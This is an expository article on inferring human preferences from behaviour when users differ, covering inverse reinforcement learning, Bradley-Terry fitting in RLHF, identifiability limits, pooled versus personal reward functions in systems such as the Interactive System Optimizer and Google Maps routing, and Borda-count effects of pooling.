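# Inferring Human Preferences from Behaviour When Users Differ

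## What does it mean to infer preferences from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of statistical methods that infer a reward function from a record of what people did. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or outcome a number for how much a person values it. The record is often a log of clicks, routes or purchases, and it often combines data from many people. Most methods fit one reward function to the whole log, as if one person had produced it.

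Suppose somebody types "panda" into a search engine, which returns a page of pictures, videos and text. A child will most likely click a picture, while an adult may prefer to read the Wikipedia article. *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (Li and de Rijke, 2017) uses this example to criticise the usual ways of scoring search engines, which count both visits as successes because both users clicked something. A mixed page of results hides the difference between the users because it has something for each of them. A phone screen or a voice assistant has room for only one answer, so the designers need some way of telling what this particular user wants.

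### A model of the user

Li and de Rijke cast the user as the decision-maker and the search engine as the surroundings in which the user acts. The standard mathematical description of such a situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of:

- a set of states, here the pages a user can be looking at;
- a set of actions, such as typing a query, clicking a result or leaving;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state;
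- a reward function r;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the user takes action a in state s. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions recorded in one session of one user. Its probability is the probability of the starting state multiplied, for every step, by the probability that the user takes the recorded action and the probability that the system responds with the recorded next state. Only the user's action probabilities carry information about preferences.

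Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and searches for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward, whereas IRL takes the trajectories as given and searches for the reward function. To keep the search manageable, analysts often assume that reward is a weighted sum, r(s) = θ·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state and θ holds one weight per feature. Finding the reward function then means finding θ. For the panda query, the features might be "is a picture" and "is a long text". In Li and de Rijke's small trial with museum visitors, they included the topic of an exhibit and the time spent at it.

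### Maximum-entropy IRL

Too many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every possible action optimal, so it "explains" any log at all. There is an opposite trouble too: people make slips and take detours, and sometimes no sensible reward function makes everything they did optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both by letting better trajectories be more probable without making them certain:

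P(τ | θ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ)

Here τ is a trajectory, φ(τ) is the sum of φ(s) over the states in it, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·φ(τ)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. The name comes from the principle that gives the exponential formula, which is to choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among all those that reproduce the observed feature averages. This is the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages.

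Fitting θ means making the observed trajectories as probable as possible. Write φ̄ for the average of φ(τ) over the recorded sessions. The average log-likelihood is

θ·φ̄ − log Z(θ)

and the derivative of log Z(θ) with respect to θ is the feature average that the model itself predicts. The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore the observed average minus the predicted average, and the climb ends where the two are equal. Suppose that in 100 panda sessions users open one item each, 70 of them a picture and 30 the article. The fit settles where the model predicts 70% pictures, which requires the picture's reward to exceed the article's by log(70/30), or about 0.85.

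If the user's true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, then any policy with the same feature averages as the user's behaviour earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. An imitator can therefore do as well as the user without recovering the right θ. For the same reason, a θ that reproduces the user's feature averages may not describe what the user values.

The trajectory formula is exact only when each action has a certain outcome. Where chance plays a part, Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the entropy of whole trajectories mixes the randomness of the surroundings with the randomness of the user's choices, and so biases the fitted behaviour towards actions with uncertain outcomes. The repair is to count only the entropy of the choices. That gives a rule for each step:

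π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the immediate reward of action a plus the discounted value the user can expect afterwards, and the sum runs over all the actions b available to the user in state s. This form, in which probabilities are proportional to exponentials of values, is called softmax.

### The same rule in economics and in RLHF

Economists had already derived the softmax rule in a different way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces it to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices and Rust's 1987 extension to sequences of choices, known as dynamic discrete choice models. These models assume that the person chooses without error. Each option has a value that the analyst can model plus a private shock that only the person sees, and the person takes the option with the highest sum. If the shocks follow a Gumbel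 distribution with scale σ, which is roughly bell-shaped, the analyst sees each option chosen with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ). The larger the noise scale σ, the less closely choices follow differences in reward.

Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models yield identical policies and identical distributions of observed records when their scales match. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a log of any length whether a user who sometimes picks the lower-valued option is making mistakes or has reasons the analyst cannot see.

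With a single step and only two options, softmax reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))/σ))

If A is worth one unit more than B and σ is 1, the person picks A 73% of the time. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and even switching a robot off as choices that follow one such rule, each made from a different set of options. They express the noise as a rationality coefficient, which is the inverse of σ. They derive the rule by assuming that people are content with an option that is on average within some margin of the best, and a wider margin means noisier choices.

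The Bradley-Terry model is the statistical basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers use the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward function, usually a large neural network, so that the marked answers get the higher scores. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

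### Where pooling enters

With records from N people, the quantity that the analyst maximises is

L(θ) = Π_i Π_t π_θ(a_it | s_it)

where i runs over people and t over the steps each of them took. The states and actions carry a subscript i. θ does not, and that missing subscript is the homogeneity assumption: the assumption that all users share one reward function.

In an early large study, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They fitted one set of weights to road types, speeds, lanes and turns, which they called the drivers' "collective utility function". On trips held back from the fit, the most likely route under these weights matched 79% of the distance actually driven, compared with 72% for the fastest route. The model allowed destinations to vary from trip to trip, but it did not allow one driver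 to dislike left turns more than another. Some later papers state this assumption of shared preferences explicitly, as *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) does for its Interactive System Optimizer. Others only imply it, by writing the utility function without a subscript for the user.

Maximum-entropy IRL uses the log only through the average feature vector φ̄, so pooling users can hide differences between them. Seventy children who always click the picture and thirty adults who always read the article give the same φ̄, and therefore the same fitted weights, as a hundred people who each click the picture with probability 0.7.

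A fuller model would give each person their own version of every term in the softmax rule, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q_i(s, a)/σ_i). The assumption that "all users are alike" therefore combines several claims, each of which can be false on its own.

One is that users share a reward function, meaning they want the same things to the same degree. The discount factor also belongs here because it measures patience, though analysts usually fix it at one value for everyone and estimate the rest.

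Another assumption is that users share a noise scale, σ. Suppose two people both value the picture one unit above the article. With σ = 0.5, the first clicks the picture 88% of the time; with σ = 2, the second does so 62% of the time. Their preferences are the same, but the second person may be in a hurry or new to the site.

The remaining claim is about beliefs and opportunities, because Q_i depends on what the user expects each action to lead to, and the choice probabilities depend on which actions are available. An adult may skip an article because they think it is behind a paywall, a child because they cannot read it, and someone on a small screen because the link is out of sight below the fold. Analysts usually assume that everyone's expectations match the true transition probabilities, which economists call rational expectations, and that everyone had the same options.

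Relaxing one of these claims while keeping the others can also mislead. If an analyst gives the two picture-lovers separate reward functions but fixes σ at 1 for both, the fit puts the picture 2 units above the article for one and 0.5 units above it for the other. This looks like a fourfold difference in enthusiasm but is entirely a difference in noise. Beliefs cause the same problem, and Rawat and Rust stress that behaviour alone cannot determine both what people want and what they expect. One solution is to study a setting where the reward is not in dispute. They cite work on professional tennis, where a server presumably wants to win the game, so odd serving patterns can count as evidence about the server's beliefs.

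### What one user's behaviour leaves open

Even with a single user, a known noise scale and correct beliefs, unlimited data of this kind would not fully identify the reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find this ambiguity with both demonstrations and comparisons. It takes a few definite forms.

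Constants drop out of choices:

- Picture 2, article 1: the user picks the picture 73% of the time.
- Picture 12, article 11: the user still picks the picture 73% of the time.

In sequences, this holds when all sessions have the same length. If users can leave early, a bonus of 10 on every page makes long sessions more attractive and so changes the predicted behaviour.

Scale trades off against noise:

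- Picture 2, article 1, noise scale 1: 73% pictures.
- Picture 4, article 2, noise scale 2: 73% pictures.

Analysts therefore fix σ, typically at 1, which expresses the fitted rewards in units of the user's noise. A user who always takes the best option has no noise to measure against, so any positive multiple of the reward function predicts the same behaviour.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that attaches a number to each state, and zero to the end of the session. Then add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from state s to state s′. What the user gains on entering a state, the user gives back on leaving it. Ignoring discounting, with Φ equal to 5 on the picture page and 0 everywhere else:

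- Original reward: click the picture 2, leave the picture page 0, total 2.
- Shaped reward: click the picture 7, leave the picture page −5, total 2.

The article stays at 1 under both, so the user's choices are the same, but the shaped version seems to describe someone who loves opening pictures and hates closing them. Kang shows that, with the noise scale fixed, rewards attached to states and actions are identifiable only up to such a potential, "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that no log can determine rewards in situations the user never enters.

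For many purposes none of this does harm. As Skalse and colleagues point out, the choice between reward functions that fit the data doesn't matter if they all lead to the same decision in the intended application. The harm comes when the environment changes. The original and shaped rewards both fit the old log perfectly, but they make different predictions if the search engine starts showing the picture on the results page itself, so that a click on it ends the session. The original reward still puts the picture one unit ahead, 2 against 1. The shaped reward loses its compensating −5, so it puts the picture at 7 against 1 and predicts that more than 99% of clicks will go to it.

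Extra assumptions or observations can narrow the choice. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features rules out most shaping terms, though the answer then depends on having picked the right features. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that observing behaviour driven by the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines that reward up to a constant. Economists more often assume that the reward of one action is known in every state. In research on serial fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, that action is to stop reading, with a reward of zero.

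Kang calls this last device a normalisation and not a restriction, because it rules out no pattern of behaviour. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are accurate. The data can never contradict the assumption, so a wrong one goes unnoticed until somebody uses the reward function to predict behaviour in new conditions. When users differ, the assumption can also make their fitted reward functions differ even if they like the thing being described equally. If stopping is worth more to a busy adult than to a bored child, and the analyst sets that value to zero for both, the adult will appear to enjoy every chapter less.

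### Logs and answers

The evidence about users comes in two forms. One is behaviour that a system recorded while people pursued their own purposes, like the taxi routes. The other is answers people gave when asked to compare two things, as in RLHF. The same softmax rule covers both, so it is easy to mistake them for interchangeable evidence.

Types of behaviour differ first in whether the analyst knows which options the person had. Jeon and colleagues distinguish explicit option sets from implicit ones. When a person compares two answers, the option set is explicit and contains only those two. When a driver takes the motorway, the option set is implicit. It includes every other route, even those the driver never thought of, and the analyst has to guess which ones to count. If the guess is good, a record of one drive is very informative, because the chosen route counts as preferred to thousands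 of others, but a bad guess distorts the inferred reward.

Logs accumulate without any effort from the user, but they cover only the situations users reached through their own actions. Li and colleagues build on logs because people rarely rate their experience, so their actions have to serve as implicit signals of satisfaction or frustration. Comparison questions can also cover situations nobody has visited, which removes some of the ambiguity that logs leave, but Gleave and Toyer note that answering them takes more mental work.

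The options each user had matter most when judging whether users' preferences differ. When two annotators compare the same pair of answers and disagree, different options cannot be the reason, but noise or different beliefs might be. For example, only one annotator may know that an answer is false. When two users' logs differ, one of the first things to check is whether the users had different options.

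## How well has it worked to treat all users as one?

Fitting one reward function to all users' records is simple, makes the most of scarce data and has produced at least one very large working system. The case for it rests mainly on two projects. The Interactive System Optimizer (ISO) redesigns a website or digital assistant around a reward function inferred from usage logs, and its developers tested it in simulation. The route recommender in Google Maps learned from millions of real trips.

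### The Interactive System Optimizer

Designers usually decide by hand what a search engine or assistant should maximise, such as clicks or relevance ratings. Li, Grotov and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Interactive Systems with Data-Driven Objectives*, proposed to infer the target from users' behaviour instead, and then change the system to give users more of it. A 2019 workshop version, *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems*, assumes for simplicity that one user generated the whole log. By 2020 Li and colleagues had turned this into the fifth of seven assumptions, that users behave approximately homogeneously, meaning they have "a shared notion of utility". This allows for small differences between users, but the method does not represent them.

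ISO works in a loop:

1. Collect a log and fit a reward function to it, for example with maximum-entropy IRL.
2. Compute how a user with that reward function would behave in the present system.
3. Swap the roles of user and system. In the original Markov decision process the user acts and the system supplies the transitions. In the swapped process the system acts. Its state is the page the user is on together with the action the user has just taken, its action is the choice of the next page, and the user's policy from step 2 supplies the transitions. The reward function and the discount factor stay the same.
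4. Solve the swapped problem with ordinary reinforcement learning. The solution is a new rule for which page should follow each user action, which means new transition probabilities for the original process.
5. Put the new system in front of users, let them adapt to it, collect a new log and start again.

A system that could show anything at any time would jump straight to the page with the highest reward. The designers therefore have to specify which pages can follow which. A hotel site, for instance, cannot confirm a booking before the guest has chosen a room and paid.

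The homogeneity assumption matters more here than in a model that only predicts behaviour. In the panda example, the picture leads the article by 0.85, so the model predicts that 70% of clicks will go to the picture. But step 4 is to find the best response, so a system that can show only one answer would show the picture every time.

### What the simulations tested

Li and colleagues first tried ISO on 40 artificial systems, each with 64 states and four user actions. In each system, they gave a random quarter of the states a reward of 1 and the others 0, drew random initial transition probabilities, and fixed which states could follow which. In every round of the loop they generated datasets of 15,000 trajectories, each 30 to 40 steps long. They scored a system by the expected discounted reward of a user who behaves optimally in it, using the true reward function.

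Some logs contained only optimal behaviour. In others, 20% or 60% of the trajectories came from an adversarial policy, which takes the action an optimal user would be least likely to take. As a benchmark, Li and colleagues also ran ISO on trajectories labelled with the reward the user had received, so regression could recover the true reward function exactly. The table gives the average value of the systems before and after optimisation.

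| Possible next states after each action | Initial system | Scored trajectories | Optimal behaviour, unscored | 20% adversarial, unscored | 60% adversarial, unscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.50 | 4.21 | 2.45 | 2.52 | 1.92 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 4.21 | 4.04 | 3.94 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 4.08 | 3.86 | 3.83 | 3.71 |

Li and colleagues list the change from 1.50 to 4.21 as an improvement of 281%, but 281% is the final value as a percentage of the initial one, and the increase is 181%. Likewise, the change from 1.50 to 1.92, which they list as 128%, is an increase of 28%.

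Every kind of log led to a better system, even when most of the trajectories were adversarial, but the size of the gain depended heavily on how many next states were possible. Unscored optimal behaviour delivered 92% of the gain from the exact reward function when there were eight possible next states, but only 35% when there were 32. Li and colleagues explain that more connections allow more possible trajectories, which makes the reward function harder to infer. Each round of optimisation also makes inference harder because it steers users through the same few states, which leaves less variety in the next log.

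A second set of experiments used neural networks for the user, the system and the reward function. States were now vectors of 50 numbers, and users had ten actions. Li and colleagues inferred the reward function with adversarial IRL, which trains a reward function to distinguish real trajectories from those of a simulated user, while training the simulated user to make its trajectories indistinguishable from the real ones. They also penalised large departures from the original system, since abrupt changes confuse people. Users did better in the optimised systems when the true reward followed a simple formula. The gains were smaller when the true reward was random, and some of those systems got worse after the first round.

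In all of these experiments, the simulated users had the same aims, represented by a single true reward function, though their behaviour could be erratic. One could read the adversarial trajectories as the work of a second group that wants roughly the opposite of the first, but Li and colleagues scored each finished system only by the first group's reward, so their results do not measure how the second group would have fared. A system rebuilt to lead people to the first group's favourite states would probably have served the second group worse, and that group would have been the majority in the last column of the table.

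The simulations are therefore good evidence that pooling works when behaviour is noisy, but they don't show how well it works when users disagree. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a real system usually serves different users, which can violate their assumption, and that the reward functions would then need to be personalised. They suggest adding user features to the state but did not test this.

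### One reward function for every driver in a region

Google Maps has applied pooling to real people's trips. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) treats each road segment as a state and each permitted turn as an action, which gives about 200 million states. Each segment has a cost, or negative reward, and the destination has a reward of zero. The recommended route is the one with the lowest total cost. Training used 110 million de-identified routes, which Google recorded over two weeks while people were using the navigation mode.

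The reward function has no term for who is driving. Its inputs describe the road, including predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and fitted separate parameters θ in each, once for cars and once for two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters. Two people driving cars in Nottingham therefore share every parameter.

The regions were partly a way to spread the computation over many machines, but the regional reward functions also differed. Barnes and colleagues tested the reward function trained in each of five cities on the other four. The effect on accuracy ranged from a 0.4% gain to a 9.1% loss, the latter when they applied Barcelona's reward function in Syracuse, New York. Local tastes may explain some of this, though differences in the roads or in the quality of the map data could have the same effect.

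A recommendation counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's actual route on every segment, and the average drive in the data covers about 100 segments. The existing method, which combined predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8% of drives worldwide. The new reward function matched 49.6%. For two-wheelers the figure rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, but this was measured in only nine metropolitan areas because worldwide data did not exist.

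*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), a post on Google's research blog, reported these results as a "16–24%" improvement. Both numbers are relative increases in the share of exact matches, equal to gains of about 7 and 11 percentage points. Rawat and Rust (2026) still describe the project as the largest published real-world application of IRL.

More than half of the improvement for cars came from adjustments for individual road segments, a part of the reward function that has little to do with taste. In the nine metropolitan areas, the old method matched 42.7% of drives, and a neural network that scored segments by their features matched 46.3%. Barnes and colleagues then gave each segment its own adjustment, adding about 360 million parameters worldwide, and the share rose to 50.3%. The choice between their new IRL algorithm and the next best one made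 a difference of only 0.2 points.

The largest of these adjustments often corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's map data marked a road as private property because it had a gate, so Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through it. The fitted reward function gave that segment a large positive correction, and Maps could then recommend the road. Pooling is the right way to use behaviour that reveals a fact about the world like this, because the gate is open to everybody and each driver who passes through it adds evidence of that.

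About half of all drives still did not match the recommended route exactly. Some of these mismatches have causes other than personal taste. The model relies on fixed predictions of travel time, so it cannot react to the day's traffic, and people also run errands and miss turns. However, Google recorded these trips while Maps was giving directions, so some people probably took a route because Maps had suggested it. If Maps sends everyone the same way, drivers will look more alike in the log than they are.

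Barnes and colleagues did not compare their regional reward functions with personal ones. They mention personalisation as a possible next step, perhaps through a hierarchical model, which treats each user's reward function as a variation on a common one. The present design is practical partly because Google can compute the reward of every road segment once, store the results and answer each request with a fast search of the road network. If each user had their own reward function, Google would have to store a separate set of values for each user or use a slower search method.

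Others have argued that drivers differ enough to justify personalised routing. *Toward personalized context-aware routing* (2015) cites evidence that route choice varies from driver to driver, and *Navigation Made Personal* (Delling, Goldberg and colleagues, 2015) criticises navigation systems for assuming "one-size-fits-all" objectives.

A pooled model can still be more accurate than a personal one. *Learning to Route with Sparse Trajectory Sets* (2018) describes a method that learns one routing preference for each pair of regions, and compares it with two methods that learn one preference for each driver. The regional method was the most accurate in every setting. This suggests that, in those data, knowing where a trip went improved accuracy more than knowing who was driving. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because the regional method can also adapt to the place, while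 the personal methods apply a driver's single preference everywhere.

### When pooling is reasonable

Pooling is safest when people largely want the same things. Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998) make this argument about conjoint analysis, a market research method that infers how much people value each product feature from how they rate or choose between product descriptions. They believe that partial or even full pooling may be feasible when the features are essentially all monotonic, which roughly means that everybody prefers more of a feature or everybody prefers less. Travel time fits this description because hardly any driver wants a longer trip, but the panda query doesn't, since the child and the adult want opposite answers.

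People who agree on the direction of a preference can still disagree on its weight. One driver may accept a much longer trip than another to avoid a left turn. This difference matters for some decisions and not others. Suppose route A takes 10 minutes and has two left turns, while route B takes 14 minutes and has none. A driver should take B only if avoiding a left turn is worth more than two minutes. If every driver values it at between zero and one and a half minutes, they all prefer A, and any pooled weight in that range gives everyone the right recommendation. If some drivers would give up three minutes per turn, that pooled weight gives them the wrong recommendation on this trip, though perhaps not on a trip where the alternative is 20 minutes longer.

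Fewer options also leave fewer chances for a wrong weight to do harm. This may partly explain why ISO did so well in the simulations with only two possible next states. In those simulations, ISO brought the value to 3.71 even when 60% of the log was adversarial, compared with 4.08 for the exact reward function.

The remaining argument for pooling is statistical, and it can hold even when people differ in ways that matter. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much more one user values the picture than the article, and has n of that user's choices between the two. With a noise scale of 1 and a true difference near zero, an estimate from those choices alone has an average squared error of about 4/n. An estimate from a very large pool of users has almost no sampling error, but it misses whatever sets this user apart. If users' reward differences are spread around the pooled value with a standard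 deviation of τ, the average squared error of the pooled estimate is τ². The pooled estimate is therefore more accurate as long as

n < 4/τ²

For τ = 0.5, the analyst needs more than 16 choices from a user before that user's own data give a better estimate than the pooled data. For τ = 0.2, the threshold is 100 choices. The formula is an approximation that works poorly for very small n, and it covers only one reward difference. A reward function with ten weights needs considerably more data per person.

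Experience with choice models supports this. Dumont, Giergiczny and Hess recount a 1981 study that estimated ten parameters for each person from 15 observations. Allowing for individual parameters improved the fit significantly, but the fitting procedure failed to converge on an answer for almost half of the individual models. *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* also reports that traditional individual-level models overfit, which means they fit chance variation in a person's few answers as if it reflected that person's tastes.

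Sawtooth Software, which sells tools for conjoint analysis, re-analysed a survey of 286 people about laptops and tested its estimates of their preferences on choices it had left out of the analysis. Estimates based only on a person's own answers predicted 52.8% of those choices correctly. Estimates for each person that also drew on all the other respondents' answers predicted 56.5%. Each person still had their own values for the features of a laptop, but their own answers were too few to estimate those values accurately.

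More data per person changes the results, but not in favour of fully separate models. Dumont and colleagues had 144 decisions about holiday travel from each person, an unusually large number. They compared models fitted to one person at a time with estimates that combine a person's own choices with the distribution of tastes in the whole sample. With all 144 decisions, the two approaches gave similar results. With more realistic numbers of decisions per person, the separate models could fit the data used for estimation better, but Dumont and colleagues caution against taking this at face value. Both approaches allow tastes to differ, so the results are evidence against fitting each person in isolation, but they don't support giving everyone the same reward function.

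## What does a single reward function capture when users differ?

The usual fitting methods return a reward function whether or not the users behind the data want the same things, and the output doesn't show which is the case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the result the utility of a "mythical user", the one person whose preferences would best explain many people's choices. This person's preferences can differ from those of the real users.

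Suppose half of a website's users choose the left button over the right 90% of the time, and the other half choose it 10% of the time. With a noise scale of 1, left is worth ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 units more than right to the first half and 2.20 units less to the second. Left gets 50% of the clicks in the combined log, so a single reward function fitted to that log gives a difference of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. That would describe a user who is indifferent between the buttons, but every user of this website prefers one of them.

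Pooling averages people's choice probabilities and converts the result back into a reward. Here that gives zero, which is also the mean of the two true values, but the pooled estimate and the mean can differ. If the left-choosers make up 80% of users, left gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the clicks. The pooled estimate is then ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, while the mean reward difference is 1.32.

The gap can be large enough to reverse the answer. Suppose that 80% of users prefer B to A by 1 unit, 20% prefer A to B by 10 units, and everybody chooses without error:

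- Mean reward: A leads by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.
- Bradley-Terry fit: B wins 80% of the comparisons, so B leads by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

An error-free choice reveals only which option a person likes better, so the fit would be the same whether the minority preferred A by a thousand units or by a hundredth of one. Errors reveal a little about the strength of a preference, since people make fewer of them when the difference in reward is larger. With a noise scale of 1, the majority choose B only 73% of the time and the minority almost never do. B's share of all choices drops to 58%, but its fitted reward is still higher than A's, by 0.34.

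*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of this pattern, in which a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, so the fitted reward function scores information about the grant below other content, and training makes the chatbot mention it less. Most students gain slightly from this, but low-income students lose advice they need to work out how to pay for college.

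The reward function in this example takes the question and the answer as inputs, but not the student's income. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences people's feedback but is not an input to the reward function. Hidden context includes who gave the feedback, which criterion they applied and any momentary error of judgement.

### Three options and the Borda count

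With three options, the pooled reward can go against the majority as well as the mean. Suppose that 60% of users rank three answers a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a. They compare every pair equally often and choose without error. The best Bradley-Terry fit puts b 0.31 units above a, although 60% of users prefer a to b, and puts a 1.24 units above c.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fit predicts |
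|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

So b has the highest reward even though most people prefer a. If the company drops c and compares only a and b, a wins 60% of the time and its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Removing the last-placed option changes the winner, even though nobody has changed their mind about a or b.

The explanation is each option's average win rate. Answer a wins 60% of its comparisons, b wins 70% (the average of 40% against a and 100% against c), and c wins 20%. An option's average chance of winning against the alternatives is its Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry learning ranks options by their Borda counts over the hidden context if the data compare all pairs equally often and the reward function can give each option any value.

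The proof rests on the condition for the best fit. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward of a is proportional to the sum, over all the alternatives, of

(actual chance that a wins) − (predicted chance that a wins)

At the best fit this sum is zero for every option, so each option's predicted win rate is right on average, even if it is wrong for every pair. In the table, the predictions of 42% and 78% for option a average to the correct 60%. Because a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate against the same alternatives, an option that wins more often on average must have the higher reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the central identity back to the mathematician Zermelo, who assumed that the data followed a Bradley-Terry model. The newer versions of the theorem drop that assumption, which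 makes them relevant to users who differ.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the same result another way for people who choose without error. Each user's reward for an option is replaced with that option's percentile among everything the user could have been offered, and the percentiles are averaged over users. A favourite that is 10 units ahead then counts no more than one that is 1 unit ahead. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, because letting a few people with extreme preferences decide may be dangerous.

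An answer can have the highest mean reward and be preferred by a majority to each alternative, yet not rank first by average win rate. In an example from one proof, answer a is worth 10 to 60% of users and 0 to the rest, b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and c is worth 2 to everyone. Answer a has a mean reward of 6, compared with 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and wins 60% of the time against either alternative. But b beats a 40% of the time and c 90% of the time, so it ranks first with an average win rate of 65%.

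Halpern and colleagues say that Borda count favours broad acceptability, and mention the classic criticism that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) constructs an example with summaries of different lengths. A third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Medium has the lowest mean reward but the highest Borda count, although it wins only 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative.

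Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the 60/40 example, the larger group could move option a into first place by claiming to prefer c to b. That would lower b's average win rate from 70% to 40%, below a's 60%.

Developers often change the rule without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues note that many collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority verdict. The fit then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, which would put option a first in the same example. Restricting the reward function, for instance to a weighted sum of features, also changes the rule. The same weights then apply to every comparison, so the best overall fit may get some pairs wrong in order to get others right. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a fit can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them.

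### A mixture of users is not a user

In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of one option beating another equal the difference between their rewards. The log-odds of c over a must therefore equal the log-odds of c over b plus those of b over a. Shirali and colleagues prove that a population's log-odds can violate this rule even when every user in it fits a Bradley-Terry model.

They suggest checking this with two equally common users, one with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for three options and the other with rewards of 1, 2 and 4. In their pooled choices, the third option beats the second with log-odds of 1.42, and the second beats the first with log-odds of 1.00. Under a single reward function these would add up, so the third would beat the first with log-odds of 2.42, but the actual figure is 2.40. The discrepancy is small because these two users are nearly alike. In the 60–40 example, it is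 so large that the fit predicts the wrong winner between a and b.

At least three options are necessary for this misfit to appear, because with two a single reward difference can reproduce any share.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the fit converges to when no Bradley-Terry model matches the data. They show that fitting amounts to minimising

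Σ w(a, b) · KL(p(a, b) ‖ q(a, b))

The sum runs over all pairs of options. w(a, b) is how often a is compared with b in the data, p(a, b) is the share of the population's choices between a and b that go to a, and q(a, b) is the share the model predicts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. The pooled reward is therefore a projection, the point in the Bradley-Terry family closest to the population's choice probabilities, with often-compared pairs counting for more. This holds for any pattern of comparisons, whereas the Borda theorem requires the two options in each pair to come independently from the same pool.

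They also tested this in a simulation with 16 items. One dataset followed a Bradley-Terry model. For the other, they perturbed the choice probabilities so that no Bradley-Terry model could fit them exactly, but the closest one stayed the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first dataset, and from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second. The fitted rewards came about equally close to their target in both cases, so most of the remaining error on the second dataset came from the model rather than a shortage of data. Because the perturbation was artificial, the 6.6-point figure can't be used to estimate the error with real users who disagree.

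### The influence of the alternatives

The weights w depend on how the data was collected. In the 60–40 example, if a and b appear equally often, the fitted reward function ranks b above a when c makes up more than a fifth of the sampled options, and a above b when c makes up less.

Shirali and colleagues find the same effect among users who choose with Bradley-Terry noise. Two equally common types of user have these rewards:

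| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

When option 3 makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, the fit ranks option 2 above option 1, in line with the means. At 4%, the order reverses. Collecting more data does not help, because the share of option 3 changes the ranking the fit converges to. In this example, however, the population splits 49.8% to 50.2% between options 1 and 2 in direct comparisons, so a very small change can reverse their order.

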